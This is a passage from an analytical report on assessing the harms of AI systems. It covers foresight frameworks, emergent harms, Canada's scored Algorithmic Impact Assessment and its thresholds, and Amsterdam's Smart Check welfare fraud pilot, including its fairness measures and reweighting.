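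Planning involves five decisions. Katzman and colleagues illustrate them with an imaginary pilot in which the US Department of Veterans Affairs offers a mental health chatbot to veterans waiting for an appointment with a counsellor.

| Decision | What it adds in the chatbot example |
|---|---|
| Who takes part | Transgender veterans and social scientists point out that the chatbot may exclude some users or handle sensitive subjects badly |
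| What counts as the system | Including the department's other services shows that veterans may come to depend on the app and use human counselling less |
| Which outcomes to look for | Looking beyond technical faults raises the risk that managers cite heavy use of the app to cut in-person care |
| Which methods to use | Deliberate attacks on the chatbot, together with workshops for users, expose rare failures and problems of trust |
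| How to respond | The team compares ways of escalating a case, such as calling the police or using support the veteran has chosen |

An ordinary test of the chatbot could easily miss the harm in the table's third row, because that harm results from the app being popular. The fifth row is useful even if the team predicts harms poorly, because a working way to get help to a user covers many kinds of failure.

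Katzman and colleagues conclude that evaluators should judge an assessment by how the team did its foresight work, what it wrote down and whether it acted, rather than by whether its predictions came true. They would apply the same standard in law. Several policies ask developers to deal with "reasonably foreseeable" harms without defining the phrase. They propose that regulators examine the process after a harm occurs and hold the developer liable if it skipped a stage or did one badly.

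This is fairer to developers than punishing every wrong guess. Some firms will comply only on paper, as Selbst also warned, but Katzman and colleagues reply that the documents will at least give auditors something to examine. The case against checking predictions also seems too strong, because a team can forecast the risk that will remain after its safeguards are in place, and that forecast can be tested even when the safeguards work. If the housing office expects three households to rank too low once a clerk types in the medical letters, and thirty do, something in the assessment was wrong.

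### Harms that appear only in use

In two papers from December 2025 that amount to one argument, Hugo Roger Paz of the National University of Tucumán in Argentina questions how many harms anyone could find in advance by examining an AI system. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025), Paz argues that regulation based on risk levels relies on three assumptions: that people can list the risks beforehand, that causes stay stable, and that rules do not change how the people under them behave. Paz thinks all three fail once a system is working among people and organisations that adapt to it and to each other. For example, a company may split up or relabel a product to stay below a legal threshold, which moves the harm to a place with less supervision.

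The housing office could have a similar problem. Applicants might learn which phrases in a doctor's letter raise their score, and those who can pay for a carefully worded letter would move up the list. Caseworkers might also trust the ranking and stop reading the files. The allocation of flats would then become less fair, even though the program works exactly as it did in the trial run.

Paz's *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance* (2025) uses records of university engineering students and treats dropping out as the combined result of students, course rules and outside shocks. When each course requires several earlier ones, a teachers' strike can turn a short delay into permanent dropout for students with no slack. Measuring each student's risk separately would miss this, because the harm is "a property of configuration, not of parts".

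The argument applies findings about universities to AI by comparing the two fields, and the papers give no comparable data on AI systems. A harm produced by several parts together may also still be foreseeable. Someone who knew both the course rules and the history of strikes could have predicted the dropouts. The argument does show that testing a model alone is not enough, and that an assessor also needs to study the office where it is used. Paz doesn't reject risk assessment, and recommends mapping the people and incentives involved and simulating rules before adopting them.

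In *Move Fast and Mend Things*, Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026, and found about 575,000 that described harms from AI or distress about them. They sorted these posts into 12 categories with 47 subdivisions, without starting from an existing list, and tracked changes over time. Complaints about AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) breaching privacy or security increased, as did complaints about employers adopting AI too early. People also described grief when a company discontinued an AI companion, a chatbot they had treated as a friend or partner.

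These numbers can't show how common each harm is, because Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, and the posts mix fears with actual events. A manual check found that about 30% of the posts the filter flagged didn't fit, and the researchers relied on later sorting to remove such errors. They left out comments because their data included only some of them. The method is still a quick early warning, and Rowe and colleagues offer it as an addition to advance assessment and incident records.

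### What an assessment can still find

The Reddit study also gives some support to assessing systems in advance. Rowe and colleagues report that their categories, built only from posts, reliably covered the risks that experts had already listed. The posts mostly added finer detail, such as distinct kinds of privacy violation. This is the closest any of these studies comes to comparing expected harms with reported ones, but the comparison is weak, since experts compiled some of their lists from earlier failures and a list for all of AI is much easier to get right than a list for one product. Still, it suggests that many harms recur, so it is useful to check a new hiring tool for the failures of earlier ones.

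An assessment can prepare for harms that do not recur without identifying them first. The housing office can make the reversible choices that Collingridge recommended, and it can let applicants complain without having to pick from a list of problems. A small live trial also helps, and Amsterdam found an unexpected result in its welfare fraud algorithm this way. Users grieved over AI companions because the product was taken away, so a review limited to what the chatbot might say or do would have missed that harm. A team that had also asked what happens when the company switches the product off could have planned a notice period, even if nobody had guessed that users would grieve.

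## Canada's scored questionnaire for government algorithms

Canada's federal government uses a scored questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, to assess the possible harms of a planned system. Officials answer questions about the system, each answer adds to a score, and the score determines which safeguards the system needs. Departments must complete the questionnaire under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, an administrative rule that took effect in April 2019. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, the central office that sets such rules for departments, maintains the questionnaire and the directive.

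The directive makes one person responsible, usually the assistant deputy minister who runs the programme that will use the system. The deployer therefore assesses itself, even when an outside company built the system. According to the current guidance, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a team fills in the form at the beginning of the design phase, when some answers are guesses but the design is still easy to change. The team fills it in again before the system goes into use, to check that the score fits the system as built. The department must publish the final version on the Open Government Portal in English and French. It must also update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change, which is a stronger duty than environmental law imposes.

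### Which systems need an assessment

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It applies to any system that makes or helps to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a permit, a benefit or a government job. This is true whatever technology the system uses, and even if an officer makes the final decision. A program that summarises an applicant's file for an officer needs an assessment, as does a small pilot that affects real applicants. A program that only checks whether someone is over 18 does not need one if the regulations clearly set that age.

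The directive does not apply to several bodies, including the armed forces and the Canada Revenue Agency, which is exempt because of its own founding law. National security systems are also exempt, although the government urges departments to comply as far as secrecy allows. The directive also excludes systems that a department developed or bought before April 2020 and has not significantly modified since.

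The cut-off date matters for Chinook, a tool that condenses visa applications into simplified views so that officers can decide faster. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) reports that the immigration department has used Chinook since 2018, and that lawyers complained that refusals became generic and seemed detached from applicants' evidence. The department replied that Chinook is a Microsoft Excel tool, not AI, and makes no decisions. Under the scope guide, neither point would exempt a new tool that did the same job, but Chinook might be exempt because of its age.

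### How the points add up

The 28 May 2026 version of the form has 65 risk questions, worth up to 169 points, and 41 mitigation questions, worth up to 77. Each possible answer is worth a fixed number of points. For a sample question in *aia-eia-js*, the Government of Canada's open-source code for the form, "Yes" is worth three points and "No" is worth none.

| Part of the form | Questions | Maximum points |
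|---|---|---|
| Risk: the project and the reasons for automating | 10 | 22 |
| Risk: the system | 9 | 17 |
| Risk: the algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Risk: the type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Risk: effects on people and ecosystems | 20 | 52 |
| Risk: the data | 16 | 55 |
| Mitigation: consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Mitigation: data quality, fair procedure, privacy | 37 | 67 |

The risk points make up the raw score. If the department earns at least 80% of the possible mitigation points, the tool takes 15% off the raw score. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the level. Level I (little or no impact) runs up to 25%, Level II (moderate) from 26% to 50%, Level III (high) from 51% to 75%, and Level IV (very high) from 76% upward.

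Suppose the housing office's ranking program were a federal system with a raw score of 90. That is 53% of 169, which puts the program at Level III. Since 80% of 77 is 61.6, the office needs 62 mitigation points to earn the deduction. The deduction lowers the program's score to 76.5, or 45%, and moves it to Level II, whereas 61 points would leave it at Level III.

The deduction lowers a project's level only if its raw score is a little above a boundary. It moves a project from Level III to Level II if the raw score is between about 86 and 99. A project with 110 points drops to 93.5, which is still Level III. A department that goes from 30 mitigation points to 60 has probably made its system safer, but its impact score stays the same because it is still below the threshold for the deduction.

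The weights also have some odd effects. The data section is worth slightly more than the section on effects. A system that scored the maximum for the type of decision and for every effect on people and ecosystems would get 60 points, or 36%, which alone is only Level II. In practice it would score points elsewhere too, but a system that uses simple, non-personal data to make decisions with grave consequences could still score lower than it should. Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 mitigation points, so a department that got no credit for it could still reach 67 and receive the deduction.

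### What each level requires

The main differences between the levels, as set out in the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, are these:

| Requirement | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A person makes the final decision | A person makes the final decision |
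| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a published description of the system | Notice and a published description of the system |
| Explanation | General, published | To the client, with any refusal | To the client, with any refusal | To the client, with any refusal |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Other duties apply at every level, such as getting legal advice from the start of a project, testing for bias before launch, monitoring outcomes, and telling people how to challenge a decision.

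The government amended the directive in June 2025. Its circulated draft, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the rules on the number of reviewers and on who makes the final decision. It proposed giving notice even at Level I and having the assistant deputy minister approve systems at Levels I and II. At Level II and above, an explanation of a refusal would have to include the main factors behind the system's output, with details such as their weights, and how officers used that output.

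In the housing example, one mitigation point decides whether a person must make the final decision on each family and whether the head of the department must approve the program. Mitigation points come from measures such as audit trails and privacy safeguards, which are worth having but do not replace an official reading a file. Losing that review may matter less than it seems, because an official who trusts a program too much adds little protection. *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, a Secretariat staff report by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies prepared for consultations in 2022, acknowledges this tendency, known as automation bias.

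Peer review is the directive's closest equivalent to independent review. The department that wants the system selects the reviewers, who may be academics, researchers at non-governmental organisations, experts from another part of government or paid contractors. Since 2023, the department has had to publish the review or a plain-language summary before the system goes into use. Bitar and colleagues had earlier found that the directive neither required departments to release anything about a completed review nor specified when the review should happen.

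### Choosing the lowest score when the answer is unknown

Officials who do not know the answer to a question are supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a department that is unsure whether it has an audit trail gets no credit for one. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because not knowing counts as low risk.

Suppose the housing team is sure of 80 risk points, which is 47% and Level II, but cannot yet answer four questions about its data, each worth three points if the answer is bad. Under the instruction, the score stays at 80. If all four answers are bad, the score rises to 92, or 54%, and the program belongs at Level III. Answering the questions can only raise the risk score or leave it unchanged, so a team in a hurry has a reason to leave them unanswered.

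The guidance gives no reason for this instruction. The instruction may do little harm at the start of design, when a team that had to assume the worst would often begin at too high a level. By the second assessment, the team has built the system, and an unanswered question about its own data is a warning sign. At that stage, it would be better to give unknown answers the highest score until someone finds out. The Secretariat tells departments to be ready to provide documentary evidence on request, but this helps only if someone asks for it.

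### The assessment of the visitor visa system

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada uses a system that sorts applications for temporary resident visas from people outside the country into tiers by complexity. For some routine applications, it automatically decides that the applicant is eligible. An officer then separately checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. The system cannot refuse anyone. Officers do not see its rules or its analysis, which should keep the system's assessment from influencing their decisions.

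Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada published the assessment on 21 January 2022, according to the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal*. Three days later, it announced in *Advanced data analytics to help IRCC officers* (2022) that it was expanding the use of analytics to all visitor visa applications from abroad. The National Research Council, a federal research body, had written the independent peer review in 2018, more than three years before this expansion and before the directive existed. The department acknowledges in its *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* record that the review does not cover everything in the directive.

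The system scored Level II. On effects on rights and freedoms, the department chose "little to no impact", arguing that the system only sorts and approves applications and follows the law. Das and colleagues, who coded the assessment and the peer review line by line, found that only nine of the 65 risk questions invited a long written answer. The department reported that it had tested for bias, kept audit trails and logged every time an officer overrode the system, but noted repeatedly that the documents were not public. The assessment gave little detail on which features of an application the system uses, how it defines the tiers, or how the sorting affects an applicant's chances or waiting time.

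The peer review was more informative. The model is a decision tree, which sorts each case through a series of simple tests that a person can follow. Because refusals were a small share of past decisions, the developers trained the model on a reduced sample of the more common outcomes so that it would not perform poorly on them. The reviewers called the approach "excellent, simple and clear" and supported retraining the model every three months, but they also recommended trying more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it is easier to explain, which is an example of a safeguard affecting a design. The reviewers mostly examined the modelling and wrote much less about how officers make decisions.

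Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums on Canadian immigration to find out how applicants experienced the visa process. Software grouped the posts by topic, and three groups, about 5% of the total, dealt specifically with visitor visas. One person asked whether 1,500 Canadian dollars was not enough for a four-hour stopover, after a friend who had declared that amount was refused for insufficient funds. People compared their own waits with the official processing time, which one of them said had risen from about 210 days to over 390. A pregnant woman whose parents had already been refused a visa once asked whether to reapply before the birth or wait a year.

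None of this shows that the algorithm did harm. Officers issue the refusals, applicants cannot see what the system did with their files, and people with quick approvals have less reason to post. Das and colleagues treat the posts as accounts of how applicants interpret the process, not as representative opinion. Still, the posts point to a gap in the department's argument that a system which only approves has little effect. If the system passes over an applicant who would have qualified, that person waits for an officer while others move ahead. The department could measure how many people this affects, and for how long, by comparing the waits of people the system did not clear with waits before it was introduced.

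The Secretariat seems to have noticed this kind of harm. In 2024 it proposed adding two questions to the form, one on whether being left out of a system's use would hurt anyone and one on how serious it would be for people to be "wrongfully included or overlooked".

### How many assessments exist

Few departments filed assessments at first. Bitar and colleagues counted five on the Open Government Portal when they wrote their report. They suggested this was because the directive applied only to newer systems, departments had moved staff to the Covid-19 response, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or which systems it covered. The Secretariat had not disciplined anyone for non-compliance. Possible consequences range from training to financial penalties for individuals.

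The total had reached 22 assessments by the time *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (2024) reported on interviews Kaye had conducted that March for the World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group. Nearly half came from the immigration department. The rest included a Transport Canada system that looks for dangerous air cargo, a Veterans Affairs tool for disability benefits, and software the national police use to sort images of child sexual abuse. The employment department filed one for a model that identifies old employment insurance claims where recalculation would change nothing. Under an earlier version of the form, the model scored 30 on risk and 29 on mitigation, which made it Level I and exempt from peer review. New assessments have continued to appear, including one for study permit extensions in November 2025.

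Nobody has published the number of systems that should have an assessment, so these counts do not give a compliance rate. GAO could measure compliance in its 1986 check of American record systems because it began with a list of them. Canada had no official list until 28 November 2025, when the government launched a public register of its AI uses. Joanna Redden of Western University had already compiled a database of hundreds of these uses, Global News reported.

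The new register lists 409 systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), by Das, Tessono and colleagues, found that 86% are for internal use and only 21% use personal information. Many of these systems, such as chatbots that help staff search documents, probably need no assessment, and others belong to institutions outside the directive, including the Canada Revenue Agency. So the difference between 22 and 409 does not measure non-compliance. The fields the researchers describe cover each system's purpose, developer, data and status, but not whether it has an impact assessment. Adding that field would let anyone look for missing assessments.

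Das, Tessono and colleagues also object that the register describes AI systems as reliable tools and leaves out what staff need to know to use them. Nearly a quarter of the entries do not specify their data, and few mention training. Some entries describe tasks where errors are certain, such as classifying or summarising documents, without mentioning possible errors. The government consulted the public about improvements between January and March 2026 and planned to publish the findings in the autumn.

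### Why departments score themselves

Dawn Hall, one of the officials who run the assessment tool, told Kaye that the points match the strictness of the requirements to the system's risk. The Secretariat sets each question's points by comparing it with the others, and answers about personal data, for example, add points. Unlike a free-form essay, a scored form also gives different departments the same questions and a published rule for turning answers into duties. An outsider who doubts the result can recalculate the score.

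Self-assessment relies on what insiders know, and Hall's colleague Benoit Deshaies acknowledged to Kaye that the quality varies. Early assessments often came from IT departments, whose staff may know little about law or social effects, and he and Hall said that mixed teams do better. Deshaies said assessments also tend to be stronger when departments work with the Secretariat's team, which is optional. He and Hall wrote the staff report that found only five assessments, along with a third author, so the government's account of the form's progress comes largely from the people who maintain it.

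Kaye argues that a number can seem more exact than the judgments behind it. The World Privacy Forum had compared Canada's form with self-scoring tools from Dubai and Ghana, and warned that mistaken or misread scores can themselves create risks, especially where the documentation is thin. The form also makes it easy to adjust answers until the result is convenient. In a 2025 version, the start page displays the running score and level, with a notice that answers stay on the user's own computer and that people can use the tool as often as they like. This helps an honest team see which design choice adds risk and change it, but a team that wants Level II can just as easily see which answer prevents that result, and nobody outside the department sees the earlier attempts.

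Publishing the assessments offers some protection, though the scores are less useful than the supporting analysis. William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, had criticised the process but told Kaye that he was surprised by one assessment, for a tool that sorts work permit applications from young people. The department had published it with a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system affects people differently by sex, age, ethnicity and other characteristics. Tao and other lawyers learned from the study that travel history, country of origin and medical requests influenced how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers had asked for such studies before with little success. The visa assessment only mentions an analysis of this kind, and a client of Tao's could learn little from that.

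The latest review, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), addressed several of these problems. It proposed that departments record complaints, unexpected effects and human overrides, and use them to correct the system, which would connect the assessment to post-deployment monitoring. It also suggested involving parliamentary watchdogs such as the Auditor General, and defining some uses as unacceptable, such as police action based only on a predicted probability of crime. A less welcome proposal was to drop the duty to release the source code of government-owned systems, on the grounds that no other government code had to be released.

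According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the June 2025 amendments increased transparency, strengthened senior-level accountability, and improved testing and monitoring. The form also grew from 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions to its present length, with more room for written explanations.

The review proposed that the responsible assistant deputy minister approve a summary of how the system meets the directive and send it to the Secretariat before the system goes into use. The Secretariat would publish a yearly overview. The summaries would give it the list of systems it lacked in 2022, at least for departments that comply. Under the draft, the Secretariat could monitor and make recommendations after receiving a summary, but could not hold a system back. Below Level IV, the department that wants the system would still decide whether to release it.

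## Amsterdam's trial of a welfare fraud algorithm

Amsterdam's welfare department developed a system called Smart Check for its own use, so the city was both provider and deployer. The city wrote assessments of the system, much as Canadian departments publish answers to questions about theirs. It also ran Smart Check, first on past applications, where the results affected no one, and then on people who were waiting for welfare payments. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes how little evidence exists on how such systems behave inside the offices that use them.

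### Fewer investigations, better aimed

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to the city's investigators. The investigators may ask for bank statements, call the applicant in for a meeting, or turn up at the applicant's home, and the applicant may wait longer for the money. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures a city official gave for the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a story by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

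The city began designing Smart Check in 2019, the year the Dutch childcare benefits scandal came out. Over six years, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, after using an algorithm to help pick out suspects. The government resigned in 2021. Amsterdam's officials wanted to investigate fewer people, find faults in a larger share of those investigations, and show less bias than their own caseworkers. As Trouw reported in *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was less to catch fraudsters than to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. According to one internal projection, the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

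The team trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which city staff had labelled as worth investigating or not. The team chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets officials see how the data led to a score. The model used 15 features, such as earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file, to give each application a risk score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went for further investigation. The team left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes.

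*Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's public entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, describes three human steps after the tool flagged an application. One employee checked whether the application really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third, from a different department, decided whether to refuse it.

### The written assessments and the advice

The city completed a data protection impact assessment, an AI impact assessment, an ethical guide and the IAMA, the Dutch human rights and algorithms impact assessment. Utrecht University's Data School developed the IAMA to help civil servants protect human rights when they use algorithms. A mixed team discusses a list of questions about why the organisation wants the algorithm, what data and method it uses, how staff will act on the output, which rights it affects and whether the goal justifies those effects. Unlike Canada's form,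 the IAMA doesn't turn the answers into a score. The European Union's AI Act requires a similar fundamental rights assessment from some deployers.

In *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) credit tools like the IAMA with making the relevant laws and values explicit, but argue that they pay little attention to the inequalities of race, class and gender already present in a policy area, which officials working there tend to regard as normal. It is hard to judge whether Amsterdam's team overlooked such inequalities, because the register entry links to the data protection assessment but not to the team's answers to the IAMA.

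The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all reviewed and approved the plan. But the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city to stop in March 2022. City staff had first presented Smart Check to the Council in late 2021. According to the City of Amsterdam, the Council objected that the model treated age, among other things, as a sign of fraud, used a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregularities, and lacked democratic control. The Council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%.

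The city answered the first objection by removing age and some other variables, and went ahead. But the objection about proportionality would have applied even to a perfectly unbiased model, so no bias test could settle it.

### The test without consequences

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the first model on applications from 26 April 2021 to 28 March 2022. Experts then re-examined the applications it had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. According to *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

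The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before they automate a task. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. This gave Amsterdam a baseline that most AI assessments lack and showed that the old process was not neutral.

### Four measures of the same model

A statement such as "the model wrongly flags one group more often" has several possible meanings, and for Smart Check they give different answers. Lighthouse Reports obtained the figures by an unusual route. The city gave it the code and the model, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to the city, whose staff ran them on the real data and returned totals. The city could not reproduce all of its own earlier results exactly, though the differences did not change the findings. These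 are the figures for the first model:

| Measure | Question it answers | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | What share of the group does the model flag? | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | What share of the whole group does it flag wrongly? | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Of the people with nothing wrong, what share does it flag? | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | Of the people it flags, what share has nothing wrong? | 39.60% | 33.33% |

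The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but against Dutch applicants on the last, because flags on Dutch applicants are more often wrong.

The figures also imply how many people in each group the city had labelled as worth investigating. Wrong flags were 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of the Dutch applicants with nothing wrong. So the people with nothing wrong made up 13.70 ÷ 25.86, or about 53% of the group, which leaves 47% worth investigating. For non-Dutch applicants, 17.68 ÷ 43.88 is about 40%, which leaves 60%. Out of 1,000 applicants in each group, that gives:

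| Per 1,000 applicants | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Worth investigating, flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Worth investigating, missed | 261 | 243 |
| Nothing wrong, flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Nothing wrong, left alone | 393 | 226 |

The apparent contradiction comes from these counts. The non-Dutch group contains more labelled faults, so a larger share of its flags are right. It also contains fewer people with nothing wrong, so the wrong flags affect a larger share of them, 177 of 403 compared with 137 of 530 in the Dutch group.

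These shares are not estimates of how many people in Amsterdam file faulty applications. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the welfare population. The shares also depend on the labels, which the city admitted were open to subjective interpretation. If staff were quicker to find fault with non-Dutch applicants, the 60% is too high and some of the flags counted as right in that column are wrong.

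Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share. An unjustified investigation can be distressing, and officials wanted each group to bear the same burden. They argued that the false discovery rate was mostly about the model's efficiency. The choice is defensible, but it can give applicants with nothing wrong different chances of being flagged depending on their group. If the city had met its target exactly and wrongly flagged 15% of each group, then with the shares above, a Dutch applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 28% chance of being flagged, compared with 37% for a non-Dutch applicant with nothing wrong. None of these measures determines whether a system is lawful. TU Eindhoven's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often unsure where such measures overlap with the legal test for discrimination and where they differ.

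### What the impossibility results prove

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, an American program that predicts reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. In the argument that followed, two groups of researchers proved that some definitions of fairness can't all be met at the same time.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova worked with yes-or-no predictions, such as a flag. Her proof rests on an identity that needs only arithmetic. Let *p* be the share of a group worth investigating, and let the catch rate be the share of those people whom the model flags. The right flags are then *p* × catch rate. The wrong flags are the right flags multiplied by FDR ÷ (1 − FDR), where FDR is the false discovery rate. Dividing the wrong flags by the people with nothing wrong, who are 1 − *p* of the group, gives the false positive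 rate:

false positive rate = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) × catch rate

For Dutch applicants this is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%. For non-Dutch applicants it is 1.48 × 0.50 × 0.59, or about 44%.

If *p* differs between two groups, the false discovery rate, the catch rate and the false positive rate can't all be equal across them, except in extreme cases such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. If Smart Check were rebuilt so that, in each group, 35% of its flags were wrong and it caught half of the faulty applications, its false positive rate would still be 24% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch ones.

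Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result about three conditions for risk scores. The first is calibration, which requires, for example, that 60% of the people who score 0.6 in each group turn out to be worth investigating. The second is that people worth investigating have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people with nothing wrong have the same average score in both groups. A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have the same share of people worth investigating or if the score predicts perfectly.

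People often overstate these results. Lighthouse Reports correctly limits its claim to groups whose true rates differ, but it writes that reducing bias by one definition "will always result in increased bias" by another, which neither proof shows. If Smart Check had made half as many wrong flags in each group and kept all its correct ones, the gap between the groups would have narrowed on all four measures. The gap in the false positive rate would have fallen from 18 percentage points to 9, and the gap in the false discovery rate from 6.3 to 4.7. Better data might make such an improvement possible. Amsterdam reweighted its old data, which adds no new information, so its method, rather than the theorem, made a trade-off likely.

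Not every pair of measures conflicts. If the model flagged 30% of each group and a third of those flags were wrong, the groups would satisfy statistical parity and have the same false positive share and false discovery rate, even though they differ in the share of people worth investigating. Only their false positive rates would differ, at 19% and 25%. The false positive share is the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people with nothing wrong, so when groups differ in that last share, equal false positive shares mean unequal false positive rates. Amsterdam's target was therefore bound to leave the false positive rates unequal, and the city could have worked that out before it trained a model.

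### Reweighting

The team knew that the city would cancel the project if the bias could not be corrected. It used reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others. Among the cases labelled worth investigating, the team gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one. Among the cases with nothing wrong, it did the reverse. This weakened the association between non-Western nationality and faulty applications in the training data.

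This worked on the city's chosen measure, as Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers at spotting applications worth a closer look. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists that the team could continue "because it was fair".

But the team had tried to correct only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened the gap. The city's bias analysis did not cover whether an applicant had children. Hans de Zwart, a former director of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom who had informally advised the city for nearly two years, warned officials by letter that a model that is fair to migrants overall could still discriminate against migrant women,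 or against migrant women in certain postcodes, and that such biases would be hard to detect.

The groups shrink quickly when characteristics are tested in combination. Splitting applicants by gender, nationality, parenthood and three age bands makes 24 groups, and 3,400 cases spread evenly over them would leave about 140 in each. The real groups would be uneven, so some would contain only a handful of people.

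### The live pilot

Sources give different dates for the pilot. The register entry gives April to July 2023, the City of Amsterdam's project overview April to August, and Lighthouse Reports June to August, while the journalists' joint story says officials set March as the start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications. Members of the city council learned of the project only in March, years after work on it began.

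More importantly, the sources also differ on whether the city could compare the model with its caseworkers. According to the joint story, a human reviewed each application alongside the model, which would have allowed a direct comparison. According to Lighthouse Reports' own account of its methods, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer make that comparison.

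The results were poor according to both journalistic accounts. The model flagged more people for investigation than the old process, although it was meant to flag fewer, and it was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

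The city's project overview is more favorable. It reports that the model "appeared to perform better" than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts can't both be right about performance, and the journalists published the totals behind theirs. The accounts differ less on bias. De Koning conceded that the city could not definitely say the model was not discriminating, and 1,600 applications are too few to be sure either way. Suppose 800 men and 800 women applied and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men. A 22% gap would then mean it wrongly flagged 98 of the women. Even if the model treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap that large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time.

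### Why the pilot contradicted the tests

The model learned from past investigations, which covered a population quite unlike the one it had to screen. More than half of those cases were labelled "worth investigating", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in general. More than half of investigations found nothing, so they confirmed a problem for less than about 3.5% of recipients, which fits the Participation Council's figure of 3%.

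A mismatch like this can easily produce too many flags. If 30 of 1,000 ordinary applications had a real fault, and Smart Check had the first model's error rates for Dutch applicants, it would correctly flag 13 applications and wrongly flag about 250. Caseworkers would have flagged about 70 in all. This example overstates the problem, because even the people in the training data with nothing wrong had drawn an investigation, and an ordinary applicant would probably score lower. Still, a threshold that looks sensible on the training cases can be much too low for everybody else.

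Lighthouse Reports suggests that this is what happened, and that raising the threshold above 0.56 would have fixed it. It infers this from the high number of wrong flags compared with missed cases in the pilot. The inference is reasonable, but nobody has published a rerun of the pilot with a higher threshold.

The reversed bias is harder to explain. Lighthouse Reports doesn't claim to know the cause, and the three explanations here are conjecture. The reweighting may have overcorrected once the mix of applicants changed. Chance may have played a part, given the small numbers. City staff's habits could also have affected the count, since they decided which flags were mistakes. The pilot's bias, against women and Dutch nationals, matched the bias the city had earlier found in its caseworkers.

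Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city says it consulted, told the journalists that if caseworkers made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model trained on historical data could learn that the group commits more fraud. This could explain the first model's bias against migrants, though it fits badly with the finding that caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch people more often.

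### The decision to stop

In early November 2023 de Zwart formally advised the city to end the project. He argued that the algorithm would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment, and that the city had not shown it to be necessary or useful enough to justify the risk. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the council that he was stopping the pilot. The council agreed the following April. De Koning and others on the team had wanted about twelve more months of testing.

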